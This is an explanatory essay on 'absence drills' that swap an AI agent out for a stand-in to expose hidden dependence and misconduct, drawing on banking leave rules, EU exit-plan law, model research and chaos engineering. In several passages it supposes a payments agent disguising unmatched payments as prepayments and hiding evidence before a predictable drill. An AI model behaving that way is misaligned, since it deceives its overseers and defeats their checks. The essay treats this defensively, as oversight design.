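A fast agent does not necessarily need a shorter absence. The length of a bank employee's absence depends on how long transactions take to clear, and the same reasoning applies to an agent, even though it may handle more invoices in an hour than a clerk does in two weeks. A supplier who bills monthly will take just as long to complain about a problem whether an agent or a clerk handles the invoices.

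Suppose the payments agent books every payment it cannot match to an invoice as a "prepayment", then spreads the total across ordinary expense accounts on the last day of each quarter. A stand-in that takes over from May 4 to May 18 pays the invoices for those two weeks correctly and sees a prepayments balance that looks normal. Nobody has to explain the balance item by item until the books close on June 30. By then the incumbent has been back for six weeks and can spread the total as usual. The drill ends too early to find out whether the payments were legitimate deposits.

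The same applies to concealed dependence. If the agent has taken over calculating a quarterly supplier rebate without people noticing, an absence in May won't reveal it, because no rebate is due that month.

A two-week absence that starts on a random day has about a 46% chance of including the end of a month (14 days out of roughly 30), but only a 15% chance of including the end of a quarter (14 out of 91). Even then, catching the date itself is not enough. The absence should start early enough for the incumbent's own payments to clear before the close, so that none of them can pass as money in transit. It should then continue until the staff have finished the close and outsiders have had time to object. If *c* is the clearing time, *t* the time it takes to close the books and *r* the time outsiders need to respond, the absence should last

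L = c + t + r

or two weeks, whichever is longer. With assumed values of 5, 10 and 10 days, L is 25 days, from June 25 to July 20. The 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models would have ended on the first day of the close.

The firm can shorten the absence by about three months by choosing its starting date. An absence that begins on an arbitrary day would have to last 116 days (one quarter plus 25 days) to guarantee that it includes one complete window of this kind.

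To choose the window for another role, the firm can list the role's scheduled tasks and every point at which somebody independently checks the results. The absence should last at least as long as the longest interval between checks, and begin shortly before one of them. An agent that resolves office IT requests may have no cycle longer than a few days, so the two-week minimum would apply. Some tasks happen only once a year, such as sending tax forms to suppliers. It makes more sense to time an occasional drill to include those than to keep the incumbent away for a year.

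Finance staff will reasonably object that the end of a quarter is the worst time to take away their payments agent. A firm doing this for the first time might start with an ordinary month-end, accepting that quarterly problems will stay hidden. Later absences should cover a quarter-end, because a provider could withdraw the model then too.

A predictable date also gives the incumbent agent, or an employee who is misusing it, time to hide evidence before the absence. India's rule deals with this by giving staff no notice. A firm can pick one of the year's four quarter-ends at random and keep the date out of any calendar, ticket or mailbox that the agent can read. Staff can still know that such absences happen. Schemering recommends that banks give the procedures to all employees, which they can do without announcing the dates.

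### Ranking the roles

Few organizations could take every agent out of service for 25 days, so they need to decide which agents come first. The Fed's guidance suggests two criteria, authority to act and access to records. Both should include indirect influence. For example, an agent that only maintains suppliers' bank details can still redirect a payment by changing an account number. The Reserve Bank of India's *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation*, a 2015 circular since replaced by newer directions, counted risk modelling and model validation as sensitive, along with the treasury. The equivalent in a company full of agents would be the agent that tests or grades the others.

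The harm that would follow if the role stopped is a third criterion. It depends on how soon the damage starts, who suffers it and whether anyone can undo it. The payments firm might score its agents from 0 to 3 on each criterion:

| Role | Authority | Access to records | Harm if it stops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paying suppliers | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Maintaining suppliers' bank details | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reconciling bank statements | 1 | 3 | 2 |
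| Answering suppliers' emails | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Summarizing meetings | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying authority by access to records gives a rough priority for a misconduct drill. Multiplying works better than adding because having both makes concealment easy. If an agent can pay but cannot change the records, its improper payments should show up in an ordinary reconciliation. Paying suppliers and maintaining their bank details both score 6, reconciliation scores 3, and the other two roles score 0. The scores are matters of judgment, so a difference of one or two points means little.

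The bank-details role is probably the best place to start. It ties for the highest score, and if the stand-in struggles, the main consequence is a few days' wait for some new suppliers. The firm can then apply what it learns to the payments role, where a failure would be expensive.

A high score for harm should affect how the firm prepares, but it should not exempt the role, because the roles a firm is most afraid to interrupt are the ones where an unplanned loss would hurt most. If no stand-in can safely take over yet, the firm can grant a waiver with an expiry date, have auditors re-check the agent's past work from original documents, and practise on a copy of the system in the meantime. It should also record that it has no working substitute, since dependence drills are partly meant to find this out. A zero for misconduct does not rule out a dependence drill either, since suppliers may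 rely on the email agent more than anyone at the firm realizes.

### Exit plans in EU financial law

European financial firms already have a legal duty that resembles part of this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 17, 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Its Article 28 requires exit strategies for technology services that support "critical or important functions" (EUR-Lex). A firm must be able to leave a provider without "disruption to their business activities", reduced regulatory compliance or harm to its service to clients. Its exit plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically", and it must identify alternative suppliers or a way to bring the service in-house.

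More detailed rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Exit from and termination of the contractual arrangements*, require a documented plan for each contract. The plan must be "realistic, feasible, based on plausible scenarios and reasonable assumptions", and must account for unexpected termination and long interruptions. Before signing a contract for a critical function, a firm must also consider whether the provider is "not easily substitutable", which comes close to requiring an estimate of replacement cost before the provider is hired.

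An exit plan still differs from a required absence because it concerns the supplier, while an absence concerns whoever holds the role. A bank could move its payments agent to another cloud provider over a weekend, with the same model, memory and standing instructions. This would help show that the bank can leave the first provider, but the same agent would still hold the role. The bank could also replace the agent with another model from the same provider, and learn a good deal about the agent's work without testing its exit plan.

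Article 28 also sets no minimum length for the test and does not explicitly require a firm to switch the service off, so a firm might try to satisfy it with a documented walk-through. An absence rule cuts the incumbent's access, but Article 30 requires contracts for critical functions to include a "mandatory adequate transition period" during which the old provider keeps working. An orderly exit under EU law would therefore look more like the Pentagon's gradual move away from Claude than the sudden withdrawal in June.

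Article 42 comes closer to a forced absence. As a last resort, it lets regulators order financial firms to suspend their use of a service from a provider that the EU has designated as critical, until the provider has dealt with the risks the regulators identified. Regulators must give firms time to adjust their contracts and carry out their exit plans. A bank could prepare for such an order by testing its exit plan in a full absence drill, with a stand-in from a different provider. The drill would also check the incumbent's work.

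## Choosing what takes over

When a bank clerk goes on leave, the work usually goes to whichever colleague is free. A firm that removes an AI agent has more replacements to choose from, and its choice largely determines what it can learn from the drill. If a fresh copy of the same model, without the agent's memory, struggles, that memory probably held something important. If another developer's model struggles, the cause could be the missing memory, the new model or both.

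### Five possible stand-ins

| Stand-in | What it can expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the same model, without its memory | Reliance on what the incumbent has stored | Reliance on the model and its developer, and mistakes that come from the model itself |
| Another version from the same developer | Prompts and checks that suit only one version | Reliance on the developer |
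| Another developer's model | Reliance on one developer's models and tools | Mistakes that most current models make |
| Simpler software | How much of the role needs judgment | Improper payments with matching paperwork |
| People | Lost skills and a shortage of staff | Gaps in the written record that staff can fill from memory |

The fresh copy is the easiest to set up, because the prompts, tools and contracts all stay the same, and this makes it a sensible first drill. If it does nearly as well as the incumbent, what the incumbent had stored mattered little.

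Switching to another version from the same developer during a drill prepares a firm for the retirement of its current model. That preparation would also have been enough in June 2026, when Anthropic's older models stayed online, but not for the Pentagon, which had to give up every version of Claude. A firm can rehearse losing all of a developer's models only by switching to another developer's model or working without one.

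Simpler software could be a program that pays an invoice only if it matches an order and a delivery note, and puts everything else in a queue. If the program can pay 85 invoices out of 100, the role needs judgment for at most 15, and somebody can read those. They will include many of the unwritten arrangements. A persuasive email can't change what the program pays, but the program will pay a forged invoice if the order and delivery note are forged too.

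A clerk who paid the suppliers before the agent arrived may remember that one of them always bills in two parts. That memory helps in an emergency, but it also keeps the drill from revealing that nobody wrote the arrangement down, which the firm would then discover when the clerk leaves.

### Separating the model from its memory

Many firms would probably start by comparing the incumbent with a new model that has no notes. This changes two things at once. A two-by-two design adds the missing combinations, so that the firm tries the old and the new model, each with and without the incumbent's memory. Suppose the payments firm gives all four the same 1,000 invoices and gets these invented results:

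| Invoices handled correctly | With the incumbent's memory | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 96% | 81% |
| New model | 90% | 78% |

Removing the memory lowers the old model's score by 15 points. Replacing the model but keeping the memory lowers the score by 6, and doing both lowers it by 18. The memory adds 15 points to the old model's score but only 12 to the new one's, so 3 points come from notes that suit the old model in particular. Either change loses those 3 points, so the combined loss is 18 rather than 21.

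The 18-point loss therefore consists of 12 points for information that any model could use, 3 for the fit between the notes and the old model, and 3 for the old model's own advantage. A manager who saw only the total might look for a better model, but keeping the memory in files the firm owns would prevent four times as much of the loss as matching the old model's ability.

People should score the results against contracts and bank records. If they score them against the incumbent's past decisions, the incumbent will be right by definition. With a separate batch of 1,000 invoices for each combination, the 3-point estimate of fit would have a standard error of about 2 points, so it could easily be due to chance, but the 12- and 15-point differences are too large for chance to explain. Using the same invoices for every combination usually reduces the noise.

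The same grid can help trace a doubtful payment. If both models approve it with the memory and refuse it without, the reason for paying is in the notes, where an auditor can look for it. If the old model approves it either way and the new one refuses it either way, the models judge the invoice differently.

The design also solves the earlier problem of whether to show the stand-in the notes. The firm can first record the stand-in's decisions without the notes, then hand the notes over and record what changes. The first decisions give an independent check, and the second are closer to what a real replacement would do. The order matters for people, who can't unread a note, but not for a model, which can start again from an empty memory.

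How well memory transfers depends partly on which models' records it draws on. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) tested this on 382 workplace tasks using "skills", written instructions that an AI system revises after studying records of earlier work. Accuracy on new tasks reached 73.1% when the skills drew on several models' records, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% when they drew on a single model's. However, skills transferred badly between jobs. Instructions for handling PDF files that the system had refined for project managers made results worse for data scientists, and vice versa. A firm that drills with different models and lets each one add to the notes might therefore find later replacements easier, at least within the same role.

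### Old habits in a new model

A new model that reads the incumbent's history also tends to pick up the incumbent's way of working. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, call this *behavior transfer* and measured it on 641 sequences of sessions, covering three kinds of task. In the shopping task, an agent bought six compatible products, one per session, from a shared budget. In travel planning, each session added a traveler whose itinerary depended on the others'. In web search, a series of smaller questions led up to a hard one. The researchers changed the model once in each run, after about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the sessions, and scored the remaining sessions.

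They used three pairs of models and swapped each pair in both directions. The first pair was two versions of Qwen3.5, with about 4 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The second was the smaller Qwen and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the third was the larger Qwen and Gemma-4-31B.

To measure a habit, such as the number of words in a search query, they compared three averages:

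π = (v_swap − v_new) / (v_old − v_new)

Here v_old and v_new are the averages for the old and new models when each continues from its own history, and v_swap is the new model's average when it continues from the old model's history. A π of 0 means that the new model works as it normally does, and a π of 1 means that it matches the old model. A π above 1 means that it has moved past the old model's average, and a negative π means that it has moved away from it.

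When each model worked from its own history, the larger Qwen used 8.18 words per product search and the small one used 3.82. When the larger model took over the small one's history, its searches shrank to about 4.5 words (π = 0.85). It also mentioned checking its work about as rarely as the small model did (π = 0.99). In 20 of the 21 shopping habits that Choi and colleagues could compare for this swap, the larger model ended up closer to its predecessor than to its own usual behavior. The larger model's history also influenced the small Qwen, which then wrote searches of nearly eight words.

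The larger model's results suffered too. It completed 62.1% of the remaining shopping sessions when it had done the earlier ones itself, but only 28.7% after taking over from the small model. Some of that drop comes from inherited mistakes, since one wrong purchase can make later ones incompatible. The researchers looked separately at sequences in which both models had succeeded and failed in the same earlier sessions, and the larger model still did 14.5 points worse after taking over. This makes it likely that the habits caused some of the drop, but doesn't prove it, because two histories with the same successes can differ in other ways.

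They then tried two ways of editing the history at the swap. One deleted the old model's reasoning and kept its actions and their results. The other kept the user's requests word for word and replaced the rest of each session with a summary. Both reduced the imitation. With summaries, only 7 of the larger Qwen's 21 shopping habits stayed closer to the small model's, and it completed 37.0% of the sessions. In travel planning, the larger Qwen completed 29.7% of sessions with Gemma's full record, 51.6% with a summary of Gemma's work, and 51.8% with its own history.

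But summaries also remove good habits. The small Qwen completed 47.5% of the shopping sessions with the larger model's full history and only 10.7% with a summary of it, slightly worse than its 12.9% on its own. Choi and colleagues recommend passing on the full history when a weaker model takes over and summarizing when a stronger one does. They also tested repeated swaps, using a method that summarizes only the weaker model's sessions. It beat the full history in all 16 settings. (What such handoffs cost in other experiments is a separate matter.)

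The experiments ran each condition once and used only models whose reasoning the researchers could read, which excluded the leading closed models. No sequence had more than 16 sessions, and the new model received the history directly in its prompt. An agent that searches a year of stored notes may see fewer examples of how its predecessor worked, so the effect could be weaker for the payments firm.

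Still, the results create a problem if the stand-in is meant to check the incumbent. The stand-in needs some history to do the work, but that history makes it less independent. Summaries help with imitation, but they can preserve false statements. If the incumbent falsely recorded that a supplier's deposit was "agreed by phone", a good summary will probably include that. For an independent check, the stand-in should therefore make its own decisions before it sees even a summary.

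### Stand-ins that make the same mistakes

A stand-in that has never seen the incumbent's notes can still make the same mistake as the incumbent. The drill's result then looks the same as if there had been no mistake.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Sharing a developer raised agreement by roughly 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models agreed more with each other, even across companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer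 agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two models can agree on them more often than random choice would predict, even if the models are not alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter baseline. It has each model answer every question five times, and uses the wrong answers of all the other models to estimate how often two models would agree on that question anyway. Only agreement beyond that estimate counts as a sign that the two are alike.

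Forecasts and estimates show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Errors by different human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Those models are no longer recent, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found much the same in 15 small models making rough estimates of quantities. Errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between two answers from different models.

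The usual formula for the value of a second opinion puts these figures in perspective. If n answers have errors that correlate at r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent answers. Asking the same model twice is worth 1.05 answers, and asking two different models is worth 1.26. Even 30 answers from different models are worth only 1.65. The small models also gave no clear sign that members of the same family erred more alike than strangers did. Taken together with the modest effect of a shared developer in Kim and colleagues' data, this suggests that a firm gains most of the available independence by using any other model, and only a little more by going to another company. It may still want another company's model in case its supplier withdraws.

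None of these tests involved paying invoices. A decision to pay or refuse also has only one wrong answer, so the multiple-choice figures don't carry over directly. The firm can run its own test with invoices it already knows are flawed. Suppose the incumbent wrongly approves 20 out of 100. Model A approves only 10, but the incumbent also approved 9 of those. Model B approves 20, and the incumbent also approved 5 of those. Model A is better at the job and is the better emergency replacement. But Model B is the better check on the incumbent, because it catches 15 of the incumbent's 20 errors and Model A catches 11.

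### Swapping one member of a team

Agents that work together can come to rely on signals that only they understand. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a *convention* as a feature of two agents' joint behavior that, once known, is enough to coordinate with them. A shared language is one example. A convention that nobody outside the team knows about is a hidden dependence, because a competent newcomer will fail for no obvious reason.

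Researchers who study cooperative games test whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners by training several teams separately and then mixing the members, a method called *cross-play*. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports a cross-play test in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on each other's hints. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with partners from separate runs of the same training method, so the original teams' scores gave no sign of how badly the mixed teams would do. In one mixed pair, an agent hinted at a particular color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as "play your second card".

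Hu and colleagues then changed the training by randomly relabeling the colors for each player, so that the agents could not build a private code around particular colors. Together with an extra training task, this raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 22.07. The agents still scored 24.06 with their own partners, so making them replaceable did not lower their score in normal play.

Language models have similar trouble, even without any training as a team. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a small game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other guesses which. The first player can signal with a light at no loss of points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal from the partner. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Since the players have never agreed on a code, the best choice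 is to remove the wall and take a certain 5 points.

Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning and guessed wrong. Gemini did well when paired with another copy of itself, so an all-Gemini team would have appeared to work perfectly. Newer versions don't necessarily coordinate better, either. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, which suggests that an upgrade from the same developer can also disrupt a team's coordination.

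At the payments firm, the word "cleared" may be a convention between two agents. The payments agent might use it for any invoice that has left the queue, while the reconciliation agent skips every item marked with it. To find out, the firm could replace each agent alone, then both together, and compare the results with those of the original pair. Suppose the two old agents handle 98% of cases correctly, the two new ones 97%, and each mixed pair about 80%. The new agents do well together, so the mixed pairs' extra errors must come from the old and new agents misunderstanding each other.

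Replacing the whole team at once would miss this, because the new agents can settle on a code of their own. A misconduct drill should still remove every copy that shares the incumbent's memory, so the firm may need a separate drill to look for conventions. If the firm finds one, it can often fix the problem by writing down what "cleared" means. A general rule against arbitrary conventions may also help. When Hayler and colleagues gave this rule to the agents in the cat-and-dog game, the agents consistently removed the wall. The same rule made agents too cautious in games where the players could safely have worked out a convention during play.

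### When people take over

People are the only stand-in that still works if every AI provider is unavailable, but a firm may not have enough of them. If the agent handles 600 invoices a day and a clerk can handle 60, the firm needs ten clerks. If it has only two, it has to decide in advance which 120 invoices to pay first. Its staff may also be out of practice.

Medicine provides the best-known evidence on lost skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths during bowel examinations. After that, the appointment date determined whether the doctor used the AI. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed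 both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 examinations.

The share of unassisted examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Poland suspended its screening program at the same time, in January 2022, which let the clinics see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could explain the drop. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits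 instead.

The clinics' figures give another reason for doubt. When the doctors used AI during the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. The gap is small enough to be chance. If it is real, either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had lowered detection with and without AI. The researchers called their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

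A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted growths of at least 5 millimeters instead of adenomas. The experienced doctors found such growths in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was not a significant change. The margin of error for the experienced group allows for a fall of about 5 percentage points, to roughly 23%, so the trial can't rule out a real loss, though any loss was probably smaller than the 6 points in Poland.

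The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would help in a long outage, but less in the first few days, when a human fallback has to work immediately. The Norwegian trial combined all the examinations after the AI's removal, and most doctors did dozens of them, so the average could have masked a brief dip at the start.

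Neither study shows what happens to people who stop doing the work altogether. The colonoscopists still handled the instrument and looked at the screen every day. A clerk at the payments firm may not have matched an invoice for a year, so the loss of skill could well be greater there. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. The firm could give its clerks a batch of invoices every few months, including some with known errors, and record their speed and accuracy on the first day separately from the rest.

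## Running the swap in live work

The payments firm can test a stand-in on old invoices at little risk because no money moves, but a drill in live work could leave suppliers unpaid. Software engineers face the same problem when they deliberately cause failures in systems that people are using, and their precautions carry over to agents fairly well.

### Google's planned Chubby outages

Chubby is a service that Google's other programs use to coordinate. When only one of several running copies of a program should be in charge, each can request a *lock* from Chubby, and the copy that gets it takes the lead. In *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, Burrows (2006) explained that Chubby's designers put availability and reliability ahead of speed. Some installations were already serving tens of thousands of programs at once.

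In *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running large systems, Marc Alvidrez describes the company's global version of Chubby, which had copies in different parts of the world. When it failed, other Google services failed too, often in ways that users could see. But it failed so rarely that the teams running those services got what Alvidrez calls a "false sense of security" and began to build on it as if it would never fail.

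Google's engineers decided that Chubby should meet its existing availability target without beating it by much. If real failures in a quarter haven't used up the downtime that the target allows, the engineers take Chubby down themselves to "flush out unreasonable dependencies on Chubby shortly after they are added". A team that adds such a dependency finds out within months, while somebody probably still remembers why it is there. Alvidrez doesn't say how many dependencies Google found this way, so his account is better evidence that Google thought the outages worthwhile than of how many they exposed.

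A Chubby outage tests the services that depend on Chubby, with no substitute running in its place. The payments firm could do the same by switching its agent off for an afternoon and seeing who reports a problem. It would learn who relies on the agent, but not whether anyone else could do the agent's job.

Google also suggests gentler methods, such as designing a service so that it doesn't run faster when demand is light. Suppose the payments agent is due to finish its queue by four o'clock but usually finishes by noon. Another team will eventually start relying on the noon finish. If the firm releases the finished queue only at four, no team can come to depend on getting it early.

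### How much disruption a drill may cause

Google can plan outages because it decides in advance how much failure is acceptable, an allowance it calls the *error budget*. In Google's *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the same book, a service with a 99.99% availability target may be down for up to 52.56 minutes a year, and a service with the same target that handles 2.5 million requests a day may fail up to 250 of them.

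Google usually sets the budget for a quarter, and an independent monitoring system measures how much of it is left. Developers can release new versions while some remains, but they slow or stop releases when it is nearly gone. A network outage counts against the budget even if the developers didn't cause it.

The payments firm can use an error budget to work out how long a drill it can afford. Suppose it handles 600 invoices on each of 65 working days, or 39,000 a quarter, and wants at least 95% handled correctly. It can then accept 1,950 mistakes. In the earlier example, the incumbent was right 96% of the time, so it would make 1,560 mistakes and leave 390 for the drill. The number of working days the drill can last is

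d = B / (v × (s − i))

where B is the number of mistakes left in the budget, v is the number of invoices a day, and s and i are the error rates of the stand-in and the incumbent. A new model working from the incumbent's notes was wrong 10% of the time. It would use up the 390 mistakes in just under 11 days.

The absence from June 25 to July 20 worked out earlier has about 17 working days. To last that long, the stand-in can be wrong at most 7.8% of the time. The firm's two clerks could close the gap by checking the stand-in's most doubtful cases, if they catch at least 14 of its 60 daily mistakes. (A drill at the end of a quarter falls into two quarterly budgets, so the firm should count over any 13 weeks instead.)

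Some failures are too serious to count against a budget. Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The second failure justifies shutting the service down. At the payments firm, a late payment can count against the budget, but a payment to a thief's account should stop the drill.

The firm also shouldn't use the budget as a reason to cancel misconduct drills. Google skips the planned Chubby outage when real failures have already used up the quarter's allowance, which makes sense because those failures will have exposed the same dependencies. But under this rule, a dishonest employee could avoid a misconduct drill by making the agent fail often enough. The firm can postpone a misconduct drill after a bad quarter, but it should set a new date straight away.

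### Chaos Monkey and the rules of chaos engineering

Netflix's Chaos Monkey, the best-known tool for causing failures on purpose, shuts down servers at random to check that the system can start new ones automatically, as *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) explains. An agent with a year of stored exceptions is harder to replace than a server, which another server can usually replace without much loss. Shutting down agents at random would mostly test whether the firm can start a fresh copy.

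The general method is more useful. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement that practitioners last updated in 2019, sets out an experiment in four steps:

1. Choose a measurable output that indicates normal operation, which engineers call the *steady state*.
2. Predict that it will stay the same in an experimental group and a control group.
3. Cause a realistic failure, such as a server crash, in the experimental group.
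4. Try to disprove the prediction by looking for a difference between the groups.

Practitioners prefer to do this with real traffic, because systems behave differently under real use. They also have a duty to "minimize blast radius", which means keeping the harm small and contained.

The principles include no explicit rule for stopping. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) recommends choosing a "Big Red Button" before any risky change, a simple action that undoes the change. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer who had submitted a change unplugged their desktop computer before the change could spread.

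Engineers can often measure the steady state within minutes, but a supplier may take ten days to complain. The payments firm therefore needs an early measure, such as the number of invoices still waiting at four o'clock, and a late one, such as corrections over the following month. It should also write down its prediction as a number. If it expects five calls from suppliers and gets 40, it should look for hidden dependence first in the 35 extra calls.

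### A staged swap for an AI agent

Before the first stage, the firm should practise bringing the incumbent back on a copy of the system. It should also check that the order to stop doesn't depend on the agent it is removing. In a 2017 outage described by Walcer and colleagues, Google's teams expected to coordinate through Hangouts and Meet, but the fault had logged 350 million users out of their devices and services. The payments firm would have a similar problem if staff reported emergencies to an inbox that only the incumbent reads.

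The limits in this plan are examples based on the firm's invented figures:

| Stage | Who handles the invoices | Move on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run, 5 days | The incumbent, while reviewers see the stand-in's unused decisions | The stand-in gets at most 210 of 3,000 wrong and misdirects no payment | The stand-in reaches a live system |
| Small share, 10 days | The stand-in for 5% of suppliers, the incumbent for the rest | Complaints per supplier are similar in both groups | Money goes to a wrong account |
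| Whole role, 17 days | The stand-in | The planned end arrives and the incumbent's old payments have cleared | Money goes to a wrong account, the budget runs out, or a backlog grows for three days |

*In the parallel run*, the stand-in receives the same invoices and emails as the incumbent, but its tools write only to a copy of the records. Reviewers compare its decisions, after any corrections by the clerks, with contracts and bank records. The limit of 210 mistakes, or 7%, is stricter than the 7.8% that the budget allows because a sample of 3,000 can contain unusually few mistakes by chance. If the stand-in passes, there is less than a 5% chance that it did so with a true error rate above 7.8%. Reviewers can save time by checking every disagreement between the two agents and only a sample of the cases where they agree, but the limit must then be even stricter.

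The parallel run tests single decisions well but conversations poorly. If the stand-in would have asked a supplier for a missing order number, it gets no answer, because the supplier is replying to whatever the incumbent wrote. The run also can't show who depends on the incumbent, since nothing has changed for anyone outside the run.

A sample of 3,000 payments gives little evidence about rare but serious errors. Even if the stand-in misdirects none of them, the true rate could still be about 0.1% (by the common rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of cases). Over the 10,200 invoices of a 17-day drill, that would be about ten misdirected payments. In the later stages, a person should therefore confirm any payment to a new or changed bank account.

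*The small share* is what engineers call a canary. Walcer and colleagues recommend one for every change. Google's engineers once made a change to YouTube's caching that they were "pretty sure" was harmless, and it crippled the site for 13 minutes. The payments firm should choose suppliers at random, rather than individual invoices, so that each supplier deals with only one agent. At 30 invoices a day, ten days yield only 300 cases, and a stand-in with a true error rate of 7% could easily score from 4% to 10%. The firm already has a better estimate from the parallel run, so it uses the canary to find problems that appear only when a real supplier answers. The other 95% of suppliers are the control group. If complaints rise in both groups, the stand-in probably isn't the cause.

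This stage isn't a forced absence, because the incumbent is still working. Colleagues can ask it for help, and anyone hiding improper payments can route them through the suppliers it still handles.

Before the full absence, the stand-in should take over the whole role for one ordinary day. This checks that the firm has cut off the incumbent and can bring it back.

When the drill ends, the incumbent should start with read-only access. The stand-in may have paid hundreds of invoices that the incumbent's memory still lists as unpaid, and the incumbent could pay them again. The firm should let it make payments only after bringing the incumbent's records up to date.

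The firm needs two emergency procedures for stopping a drill, one that restores the incumbent and one that keeps it out. If the stand-in is failing, the firm should bring the incumbent back. But if the stand-in has found payments that nobody can explain, bringing the incumbent back could give it a chance to change the evidence, so clerks should handle urgent payments while somebody investigates. Chaos engineers rarely have to make this distinction, because a server won't tamper with evidence and restoring it is usually safe.

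### Notice and surprise

If staff know the date of a drill, they can clear the backlog, put off awkward requests and ask the incumbent for anything they expect to need. This preparation makes an announced drill safer and a good way to start, but it also makes the firm look less dependent on the incumbent than it is.

A surprise drill gives a better idea of how an emergency would go, but it carries more risk because staff who think the failure is real may cancel other work or attempt a risky repair. Walcer and colleagues report that during a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, a risky procedure for reducing the load caused a cascading failure instead of fixing the problem. Someone who knows about the drill should therefore be on duty to tell staff it is a drill before they do anything drastic.

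Under the compromise suggested earlier for quarter-end absences, staff know the rule but not the date. Google's practice is similar, since a team there can know that Chubby will go down in any quarter without enough real failures. Staff don't know when to clear the backlog, but they can still write down the supplier arrangements they know about, which the firm wants anyway. This compromise seems the best choice for most dependence drills after the first.

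In a misconduct drill, the incumbent shouldn't know the date of the full swap, but the staged procedure can give it away. The incumbent might notice when 5% of its suppliers disappear, and so might an employee who is misusing it. The firm could run parallel tests and hand small shares of the work to the substitute at random times throughout the year, and follow only one in six of these with a full swap. Anyone hiding something would then have to remove the evidence about six times for every full swap.

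### What fault-injection experiments on agents have tested

Researchers have begun to apply chaos engineering to AI agents. Most leave every agent in place and disturb its tools, messages or connection to the model.

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) ran 1,280 trials in simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old. The test software made tools time out, refuse requests that came too quickly, or return incomplete data. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the only faults were timeouts and 93.75% when the only faults were refusals. Each condition had only 80 trials, so this is a difference of four tasks. A simple agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while a more complex one that reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52.

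AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool that intercepts the model's responses before they reach the agent. Its developers tested 65 kinds of disturbance on five agent systems with four models. MapCoder, which passes work down a fixed line of agents, lost about 49 percentage points on a standard coding test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the coding results, MapCoder did worst with every model, but another system, EvoMAC, lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other models. These results don't support the developers' conclusion that the systems ranked the same for robustness with every model.

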